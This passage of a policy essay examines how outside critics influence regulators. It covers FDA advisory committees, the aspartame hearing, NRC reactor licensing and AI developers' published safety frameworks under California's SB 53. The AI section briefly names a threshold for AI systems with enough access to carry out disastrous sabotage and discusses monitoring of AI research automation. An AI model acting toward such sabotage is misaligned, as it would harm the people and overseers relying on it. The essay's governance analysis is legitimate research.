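Researchers have also drawn conclusions about FDA's motives from the same numbers. The health policy scholar Genevieve Kanter argued that FDA seemed to have been "looking for reasons to approve drugs", but added that this need not be a problem if the public wants fast access to new treatments and accepts the risk (Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, goes further and interprets the pattern as FDA using committees for public legitimacy while avoiding a second meeting before a controversial reversal. The data are also consistent with FDA having seen good new evidence and not wanting to spend months arranging another meeting.

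The FDA was more likely to disagree with a divided panel than with a united one. Pressure from a strong majority could explain this, but drugs that divide a panel are also the ones on which two competent reviewers would most often disagree.

The effect of public speakers is even harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement between the FDA and its panels was not associated with public speakers' statements, media coverage or panel members' conflicts of interest. Speakers could still have an effect, because if one persuades both the panel and the agency, the two will agree, and the study would not distinguish that case from any other agreement.

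Outsiders can also push FDA towards approval. In 2016 a panel voted seven to three, with three abstentions, against full approval of eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A majority also voted against faster, provisional approval, although one member said he had meant to vote for it. After a public outcry and an argument inside the agency, FDA approved the drug. Patients and their families had a specific goal and a personal stake in the result, and critics of weak evidence seldom have such visible support.

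A disagreement in 2026 may be more informative. On July 30, a panel supported Replimune's melanoma treatment despite FDA scientists' persistent concerns and two earlier rejections (Gardner 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). If the FDA approves a drug after such a vote, the vote is a likely cause, unless the company has also supplied new data or the agency's leaders have changed.

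### Fewer referrals and the disputes of 2025

These figures leave out the drugs that FDA never sends to a committee. An earlier study by Daval and other colleagues found that committees had reviewed 24 percent of the 482 new drugs FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. The yearly share fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022).

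FDA may have become better at identifying the cases where it needs advice, and meetings take a lot of work for both the agency and the company. The pandemic may have contributed, but the decline started well before it. FDA has given only broad reasons for not referring particular drugs, so outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped committee review for easy cases or for embarrassing ones. Daval and his co-authors recommended that FDA publish criteria for referral, which people could compare with its choices.

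In 2025 the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings and went against the panel's vote after three of them, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603, a leg-pain injection, after a positive one. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement from 2020 to 2024 at 16 percent.

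Seven meetings are too few to establish a change in policy. If FDA still had a 16 percent chance of departing from each vote, it would depart from at least three of seven about 9 percent of the time. The three decisions also went in different directions, so they do not show that FDA had become consistently stricter or more lenient.

There was better evidence that FDA's leaders had lost interest in the meetings. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the head of its drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a great deal of work. He later seemed to back away from this, and he resigned in November. FDA had also held two "expert panels" that summer, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. These panels do not have to follow the law on advisory committees, and medical experts criticised them as one-sided.

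Meetings on individual products resumed in 2026. On June 18 a panel unanimously backed the Moderna flu vaccine, which FDA had refused to review earlier in the year (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). On July 29, the day before the Replimune vote, another panel decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

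A meeting the week before had shown that a panel of outsiders does not always guard against weak evidence. The panel narrowly endorsed letting pharmacies make preparations of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe or beneficial, as Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Members backed two of them by eight votes to six, with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. The votes concerned a list of ingredients for pharmacies, not drug approvals.

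It is unclear how long the revival will last. FDA got another acting commissioner in December 2026, and some analysts expect it to go without a permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). FDA has broad freedom to decide when to call a meeting, so each new set of leaders can change how often it consults outside experts.

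### Aducanumab: critics lost at FDA and then won at Medicare

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two main trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. When the rest of the data came in, a high dose seemed to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. Some FDA officials found the successful trial persuasive, while an agency statistician did not.

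FDA took the drug to its committee on neurological drugs in November 2020. The agency and Biogen filed a combined document instead of separate ones. At a 2024 conference, a moderator called the lack of a point-counterpoint document a missed opportunity for FDA to explain itself. Ten of the committee's eleven voting members concluded that the data did not adequately show the drug worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*.

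FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid. Officials had told the panel at the meeting that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on the argument that FDA used to approve the drug. Three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of 298 votes with Daval.

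FDA's drug centre published a "response and rebuttal" that went through the committee members' concerns, which it rarely does when it approves a drug despite a negative vote. But it published this with the approval, so the committee could not reply before the drug went on sale.

The critics' objections had more effect at Medicare, the public insurer that covers most Americans aged 65 and over. Medicare applies its own legal test of whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary", and it takes public comments before making a national coverage decision. It published a draft decision in January 2022 and received more than 10,000 comments. In April it decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in an approved randomised trial. Most people with Alzheimer's are old enough for Medicare, so the decision removed most of the drug's potential market. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would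 stop selling the drug.

Medicare did not have to follow FDA's panel, and it had other reasons for caution, including the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Biogen had also launched the drug at $56,000 a year, and some large hospitals had already refused to give it. No one can tell exactly how much the panel's vote influenced Medicare's decision. But Medicare would pay only if doctors collected evidence of benefit, and the lack of that evidence had been the panel's main objection. Critics who had failed to persuade FDA could turn to Medicare as a second decision-maker, with a public record of what independent experts thought.

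The Medicare decision also affected companies outside the dispute because it covered every antibody of the same type. As a result, patients had little access to a similar drug, lecanemab, until it won full approval in July 2023.

### MDMA-assisted therapy: misconduct reports and missing data

Lykos Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve MDMA (ecstasy) as part of talk therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In its two main trials, which had about 200 participants in total, people who took MDMA improved more than people who took a placebo. However, most participants could tell which they had received, so their expectations may have affected the results.

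Outsiders raised a different concern, about how trial participants had been treated. In an earlier trial in Canada, one of a participant's two therapists had begun a sexual relationship with her. Critics also reported that some people in the later trials had felt pressure to describe their experience positively and to keep quiet about harm. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses the value of new treatments, discussed such concerns in a report before the panel met and judged the evidence insufficient. Other critics had filed a citizen petition with FDA, and at the open public hearing on June 4, 2024, several people described the alleged misconduct.

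FDA's scientists had also found that Lykos did not systematically record effects such as euphoria, which the agency needed to judge the risk of abuse. They questioned how long the benefits lasted and how much the failure to conceal the treatment had affected the results. The panel voted nine to two that the data did not show the therapy to be effective, and ten to one that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, even with the restrictions FDA had proposed. In August FDA rejected the application and asked for another large trial. The same month, a journal retracted three papers on earlier MDMA trials because of unethical conduct at one site.

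Supporters of the therapy later blamed the result on a small activist group, Psymposia, whose members and associates had spoken at the hearing. They probably overstated the group's influence. FDA staff had published their criticisms before the hearing, and the lack of effective blinding could have led to rejection even without any report of misconduct. Lykos said that the concerns in FDA's rejection letter echoed those from the meeting, but this doesn't show how much influence the speakers had compared with the staff or the panel.

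The reports of misconduct most likely mattered because they gave the panel a reason to doubt the data, even though a single therapist's behaviour in an earlier trial is little evidence of whether MDMA relieves trauma. If participants felt they should not mention bad experiences, the trials' safety figures are too favourable, and the staff had already shown that some side effects were missing from the records. Several panel members raised the allegations in their discussion. The critics had five to ten minutes each at most, but they were speaking to people who could question the company and whose vote FDA would have found awkward to ignore.

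### Whether to keep the votes and require reasons

After the dispute over aducanumab, FDA considered changing how its committees work. Robert Califf, then the commissioner, argued from early 2023 that the meetings should allow a fuller discussion and focus less on the vote. A yes-or-no vote can hide a member's view that a drug works only for the sickest patients, or that FDA should approve it with a strong warning. Small differences in the wording of the voting question may also change the result, and Daval and colleagues found that FDA's wording for the same basic question varied substantially.

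Two of Califf's senior officials publicly disagreed with him. Peter Stein, who ran FDA's new drugs office, said that a vote makes members explain why they are for or against a product. Pazdur said that companies "hear what they want to hear" in meetings with FDA's reviewers, and that a vote gives everyone clarity. His argument also applies to the agency. If a panel only discusses a product, officials can choose the remarks that support their decision, and nobody can say for certain that the officials went against the panel's advice.

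Committee members strongly support voting. In a survey of more than 400 current and former members by the consultancy 3D Communications, 95 percent favoured votes on the benefits and risks of medical products, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The federation also interviewed 30 members, and 87 percent of them gave voting the highest score for importance. Members have an interest in their committee's power, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly they feel than of whether votes improve decisions. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) wants the FDA's guidance to call for a vote at every meeting that reviews a medical product.

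Requiring FDA to explain why it departed from a committee's advice would probably help critics more than guaranteeing a vote. In the same survey, 94 percent of members said FDA should have a process for telling them why it decided against their advice. In 2022, Daval and his co-authors proposed the aducanumab rebuttal as a model and compared it to an agency's response to comments on a proposed rule. A written answer would show whether FDA had new evidence, disagreed with the panel about the old evidence, or accepted more risk. It would also give other decision-makers, such as Medicare, something specific to examine.

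Such a duty could also make FDA call fewer meetings. If the agency expects a negative vote, it can avoid having to explain itself by not asking the panel. It must then write a summary of why it held no meeting, but that summary can be short. By 2021 it was already approving 94 percent of new drugs without a committee's review. A duty to answer the panel would therefore work best alongside published criteria for when a drug must go to one, so that FDA could not avoid the duty by skipping the meeting. The criteria could also specify when a drug has to return to the panel, since most of the drugs that FDA approved after a negative vote never did.

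## Hearings in which the critic is a party: aspartame and nuclear licensing

A party to a trial-type hearing can do much more than a commenter on a draft rule, who submits a document, or a speaker at a drug advisory committee, who gets a few minutes at a microphone. The party files a specific objection, sees the other side's evidence, presents witnesses and can often question the other side's witnesses. A neutral decision-maker then rules on the objection in writing and gives reasons based on that evidence. Critics of the sweetener aspartame obtained a scientific version of this procedure in 1980, and opponents of nuclear reactors can still ask for a hearing. In both fields, the head of the agency can overrule the people who heard the case.

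### The objections to aspartame and the audit

A US company may add a new substance to food only after the FDA approves it. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) explains that the company must show a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, while the agency does not have to prove the product dangerous. If the evidence falls into a "grey area" between proof of safety and proof of danger, the company may have to do more tests. According to GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), people have 30 days after an approval to object and ask for a hearing, and the FDA must hold one if they have reasonable grounds.

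In July 1974 the FDA approved the drug company G.D. Searle's aspartame for dry foods such as breakfast cereal. John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St. Louis, had studied how certain amino acids, including one of aspartame's two main components, damaged animals' brains. He and James Turner, a lawyer representing himself and a consumer group, objected to the approval. They worried mainly about brain damage in children. Both gave up their right to a formal hearing before a judge in return for a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three scientists from outside the agency. The FDA had never used one before. Searle agreed not to sell aspartame for the time being.

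The board did not meet for more than five years. FDA investigators had found faults in Searle's animal studies of two drugs, and in 1975 a task force examined more of the company's work, including 11 aspartame studies. The task force found such serious problems in some of the studies it reviewed that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to judge how toxic the products were. The FDA suspended the approval in December 1975 and arranged an audit of 15 aspartame studies. Its own staff checked three, and a group of university pathologists checked the other 12 at Searle's expense, examining 39,000 tissue sections. The audit was mainly meant to find out whether Searle's reports matched its raw data, not whether aspartame was safe. The auditors found many small discrepancies but none they thought would change the results.

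Olney and Turner were not responsible for most of this delay, because the investigation began with the drugs. But they had some influence on the audit, which included three studies they had suggested. In 1978, while preparing for the hearing, Olney also went through the studies in the FDA's files. He counted 12 brain tumours among 320 rats that had eaten aspartame and none among 120 that had not. The FDA's food bureau disagreed with his interpretation, but the commissioner added the question of brain tumours to the hearing, and it was the only one on which the critics won.

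### The board's ruling on the rats

Searle, the food bureau, and Olney and Turner each nominated scientists, and the acting commissioner chose one board member from each list. The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980.

It rejected the objection about brain damage. An adult would have had to swallow about 600 aspartame tablets at one sitting to reach even the lower danger level for pregnant women. The board was less satisfied with the evidence on tumours. Searle's two-year rat study had the following results, including one tumour in the control group, which ate no aspartame:

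| Group | Rats | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 120 | 1 |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 |

If aspartame caused the tumours, rats on higher doses should generally have had more of them, but the number of tumours rose and fell as the dose increased. The board combined the two lower-dose groups (5 tumours in 160 rats) and the two higher-dose groups (7 in 160), and saw a possible upward trend. A second long study had shown no such trend, but the board discounted it because 3.5 percent of its control rats had developed brain tumours, a rate the board called "bizarre" compared with published figures.

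The board concluded that the studies did not rule out a link with brain tumours, and in October 1980 it revoked the approval until Searle had done more tests. This ruling was binding unless the commissioner overturned it, whereas an advisory committee can only recommend such a step.

Turner had also wanted the board to examine how carefully Searle had run its studies. He had a photograph of animal feed containing large lumps of a substance that forms when aspartame breaks down, which suggested that rats could have eaten around the lumps. The board refused, saying that it could not inspect the quality of every study in a three-day hearing and that the auditors had already dealt with the matter. This objection fell outside the hearing's questions, which the critics had helped to define.

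### The commissioner's reversal

Searle and the food bureau challenged the ruling, and they were right about several errors. The board had said that two rats with tumours died at 8 and 16 weeks, but they had lived about 69 and 76 weeks. Regrouping the doses after seeing the results also made a false trend more likely. One tumour in the highest-dose group had probably started before the rat was born, and so before it ate any aspartame. The National Cancer Institute had found brain tumours in 2.2 percent of 368 untreated rats of the same strain, close to the roughly 2 percent in Searle's control groups.

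The new commissioner, Arthur Hayes, took advice from an internal panel. Neither he nor the panel could discuss the case privately with the food bureau, which had argued for approval at the hearing. Of the five panel members who reviewed the tumour question, three did not think the studies had settled it. The panel's statisticians calculated that Searle's studies had only a 27.9 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent increase in the tumour rate. A reliable test would have needed 320 rats of each sex at each dose, instead of 40. Other members replied that Searle had made up for the small numbers by feeding the rats very large doses.

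The statisticians' objection was better than the board's, because correcting the board's mistakes does not answer it. But the panel raised it after the hearing, when the parties could no longer argue about it before the board.

In July 1981 Hayes upheld the board on brain damage, reversed it on tumours and approved aspartame. As extra support he cited a Japanese study that Searle had submitted after the board ruled. He acknowledged that the hearing's participants had not critiqued it. A government lawyer on the panel told GAO that Hayes could not use the study to support approval, while Hayes maintained that he had enough evidence without it.

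GAO found that the FDA had followed its procedure and saw no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve aspartame, but it did not judge the science. Walle Nauta, the board's chairman, said in 1986 that he saw no reason to withdraw the approval, though he still thought the board had been right to ask for more proof. Two of the three doubters on the internal panel said they would not have approved aspartame.

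The hearing gave Olney and Turner more than a comment period would have. They obtained a ruling that kept the product off the market for another nine months, and Hayes had to answer the board's findings in a long published decision. Hayes also noted that Searle had carried out much of its research on human volunteers after the first approval, so the delay produced better evidence. But Hayes still decided how much doubt was acceptable. In September 1980 an earlier commissioner had refused to approve another sweetener, cyclamate, after a formal hearing, partly because its safety was unproven (FDA's *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980)). That decision shows that an official applying the same legal test could refuse approval, though it does not show that Hayes was wrong, because the evidence in the two cases differed.

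The critics also had to win the right to a new hearing for each new use. In 1983 the FDA approved aspartame for fizzy drinks, which it had earlier called probably the largest potential market. It denied Turner and another objector a hearing, saying that the board had already covered some of their points and that they had not substantiated their concerns. They sued and lost. The board had included drinks in its estimates of how much aspartame people would consume, but it could not legally decide whether to allow aspartame in them.

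### How a critic gets a nuclear hearing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it must grant a hearing to anyone "whose interest may be affected" if they make an acceptable request. The critic submits "contentions", which are specific claims that an application breaks a rule or leaves something out. A licensing board of legal and technical judges decides which contentions to admit and then hears them. A critic admitted to the hearing is called an intervenor.

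Standing is easier to establish in NRC hearings than in the courts. The NRC presumes that people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor have standing. Companies argued in 2009 that a major accident was too unlikely to count as an injury, and the commissioners twice rejected the argument. According to the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, they reasoned that neighbours would face a realistic threat if radioactive material did escape, however improbable an escape was. The opponents of the particle collider lost in court on almost the same question of whether an unlikely accident counts as an injury.

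Getting a contention admitted is much harder. Until 1989, critics only had to state a contention with "reasonable specificity" and give a basis for it, and some copied theirs from disputes about other reactors. In one case over the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, opponents proposed 500 contentions. The board admitted 60 (12 percent) for the exchange of evidence, and the parties eventually litigated about 10 (2 percent). These rates are not typical, because the NRC history cites the case as an example of abuse of the system.

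Since 1989 a critic has had to give supporting facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute with the application. The critic must usually do this near the start of the review, before the NRC's staff publish their evaluation. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing boards, had proposed in 1982 that critics file later, when they could see more of the staff's work. The commissioners chose the stricter test instead.

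A critic with an admitted contention may still lose on the merits. Opponents of renewing the licence for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey raised several contentions about corrosion in a safety structure. The board admitted one but rejected it after considering the evidence, and the NRC renewed the licence.

### The Long Mott reactors

A recent dispute shows how a company can end a case before the hearing. In March 2025, Long Mott Energy applied to build four gas-cooled reactors in Calhoun County, Texas. In August, an environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, asked for a hearing. The group had already gained access to sensitive parts of the application under a protective order, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026). Outsiders rarely see such evidence in other procedures. Waterkeeper based one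 contention on it, but the board rejected that contention.

The NRC's staff at first told the board that narrow parts of three contentions deserved a hearing. The company then filed more information on fuel testing, flooding and spent fuel storage, and the staff changed their position on some of the contentions. In January 2026 the board admitted only claims about whether the company could pay for the project, which it reworded as two contentions. According to Long Mott Energy (2026), one alleged that the company did not qualify for an exemption from the usual financial requirements. An NRC transcript shows that the other depended on whether a federal award would cover at least half the construction costs.

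The company supplemented its application again, and the board dismissed one contention in March and the other in June because the new information had made them moot. Waterkeeper tried to challenge the additions with new or amended contentions, but the board found these inadmissible and closed the case.

Waterkeeper's objections probably made the application more complete, though the company might have supplied some of the information anyway. The group never got to test the company's case at an evidentiary hearing. As in the bacteria and Boston laboratory cases, the critic found gaps that the other side could fill.

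The applicant also had an easier route to the commissioners, who have reviewed the boards' decisions themselves since the NRC abolished its appeal panel in 1991. Long Mott Energy could appeal as soon as the board admitted Waterkeeper. Waterkeeper had to wait until July 2026 to seek review of the contentions it had lost, and the company replied that this review was "in the discretion of the Commission". When the commissioners dismissed the company's appeal as moot in August, they had not yet ruled on Waterkeeper's petition. In that order, the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), they also called the 50-mile presumption a policy question "worthy of our careful consideration" for new types of reactor. If they narrow the presumption, neighbours of those reactors may have to prove a likely injury.

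### Delay, safety and the new timetable

Critics of nuclear hearings say the hearings mostly add cost. In *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the law firm Orrick complains of long disputes over issues that sometimes have little effect on safety. The NRC history cites a 1981 study by Quirk and Terasawa, who found that reactors entering the licensing process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. They expected those entering in 1970 to take more than twelve years, and found that cases with intervenors tended to last longer.

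Troubled projects may attract more opponents, as with lawsuits over environmental studies. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also gave regulators and opponents new safety questions to resolve. Even James Tourtellotte, the NRC lawyer who led the push for stricter rules, listed the hearing process as one of several causes.

Evidence that intervenors made reactors safer is harder to find. In 1976 the commissioners called public participation "a vital ingredient" in the full consideration of licensing issues, but that is a statement of principle. Counting the contentions intervenors won would miss cases like Long Mott, where a company ends the dispute by adding an analysis. A better test would compare the same application before and after a critic intervened, and check whether the changes affected the reactor or only the paperwork.

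The 2024 ADVANCE Act and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 both called for faster licensing. According to the NRC, the order told the agency to finish licensing within 12 to 18 months. The agency proposed new hearing rules in March 2026 and announced the final version on October 30. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency aims to complete most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

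Licensing boards will still hear the cases, and the law firm Pillsbury found that the proposal left the tests for standing and contentions largely alone. The timing of hearings changes much more. They used to start only after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review, but they will now start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. A critic may therefore have to present a case before the staff have reached their conclusions, and could miss weaknesses that the staff later uncover. The NRC said the March proposal also aimed to reduce the exchange of evidence between the parties. This would save everyone work, but it would disadvantage the critic more than the company, which already has the documents.

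The expected savings are modest. The NRC projected that the March proposal would save $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*. An earlier decision could be worth far more to a company with a reactor waiting for a licence. But firm deadlines alone could give companies much of that benefit, without requiring critics to argue their case before the staff finishes its review.

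## Published safety frameworks: holding an AI developer to its own rules

An opponent of a nuclear reactor can point to one of the NRC's rules and argue that the license application breaks it. For frontier models, developers usually write the most detailed safety rules themselves, in their safety frameworks. California has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026, so a critic can now accuse a company of breaking the law by breaking its own rules. The accusation's chance of success depends on how specific the rules are, and the developer can rewrite them.

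### What Anthropic's framework commits it to

Besides listing risks, thresholds and safeguards, a framework usually names the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

- systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
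- systems that can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones
- systems with so much trust and access that they could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage
- systems that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, starting with AI research.

Anthropic lists its own plans for each threshold in one column and its stricter recommendations for the whole industry in another. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with full access could get little help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

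Anthropic promises to delay models that can automate AI research until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. To enforce these promises, a critic would need evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which outsiders rarely have.

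Anthropic's framework does not specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company dropped fixed tests in October 2024, saying they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and now requires itself to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. This is sensible when tests go out of date within months, but it means critics cannot point to a failed test and demand the promised response.

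Anthropic's own experts draft each risk report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report in advance only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

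### Where an outsider's objection can go

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its safety framework. The company must investigate promptly, record its findings and tell the board about the reports every quarter. The framework gives outsiders no such channel. They take part mostly by invitation, when Anthropic asks trusted experts to comment on a draft or asks an outside organisation to review a risk report. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

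Uninvited criticism has changed the text at least once. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers told it that two passages were unclear. Anthropic (2026) credits those readers with the changes it made in April, which clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to the abilities of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers, and that the company could pause development whenever it saw fit. This is unusually good evidence of outside influence, because Anthropic named the objection as its reason. The influence seems to have been small, though, since Anthropic said that neither change significantly altered the policy's substance.

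### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It does not have to publish a draft or answer comments first, as a US agency normally would before changing a rule.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed five groups of recent changes to the framework. The version history supplies the details:

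- **AI research.** It redefined the threshold for automating AI research.
- **New weapons.** It rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons so that it concerns replacing scarce specialists.
- **Dates.** A risk report may now describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication.
- **Redactions.** Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version. It must show the complete report to at least 200 employees, where it previously had to show it to all staff with regular clearance.
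- **Review.** The trust may request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

Some of these changes help critics. A reader who knows that Anthropic has removed a passage can at least ask about it, and the trust's new powers make it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review of the August report. The change to the weapons threshold is more questionable. Thezvi accepts that replacing specialists is a reasonable main worry but objects to ignoring other ways a model might help. In September, Anthropic used the new wording to determine that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. An outsider disputing that determination had to argue about a definition the company had adopted less than four months earlier.

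Much can depend on how a threshold is defined. Anthropic considers its AI research threshold crossed if models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress runs at twice its normal pace, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the framework's example of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

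In July, Anthropic added that a constant or slowing pace does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace may just continue. A critic could reply that progress would speed up sharply as soon as the shortage ended, before the company had added the safeguards.

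Thezvi expects any leading developer to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it. Anthropic did not stay below its amended threshold for long. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's July models were already past an early warning threshold.

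The announcement shows that a developer will sometimes apply an awkward rule to itself, but its practical effect is less clear. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include better security research and closer monitoring of its AI development, but not stopping. It must also obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. But in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The wording therefore allows for the company to have met the threshold when none of its released models has, and the review requirement depends on the models.

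Developers have also loosened rules they found hard to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, one of several lapses it thought posed minimal risk. Its new framework extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The February 2026 rewrite went much further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for everyone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

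*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, partly defends Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, but if a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes a burden, critics can use the promise mainly to embarrass the company, unless the law gives them further recourse.

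### A score of 18 percent

Anthropic's framework is more detailed than most. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored how far each framework met 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so that a company could dispute any of them.

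Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have improved substantially without inventing anything new.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
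| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The frameworks are weakest in areas a critic would need to rely on. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most said only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, or would act "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

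The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The group also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and it judged the developers against a risk management model that one of its members had helped to design. A less demanding standard would have produced higher percentages. The finding about vague wording is more robust, because anyone can check the quotations. Since the scoring, Anthropic has rewritten its framework, and OpenAI published a new one in May 2026.

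### What SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Act lists topics the framework must cover but lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. A developer may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

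With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with the framework, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A critic with clear proof of a broken promise must still persuade that one elected official to act, and the Act does not require the official to explain a refusal. The attorney general may also hesitate because it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out. For example, a company that promised to act "as appropriate" can nearly always say that it did.

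This gives developers a reason to promise less. It may also encourage them to keep their best-known framework separate from the one the law enforces. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has two frameworks. A critic must first work out which document contains the promise. No court has decided whether breaking a promise in a voluntary framework can violate SB 53.

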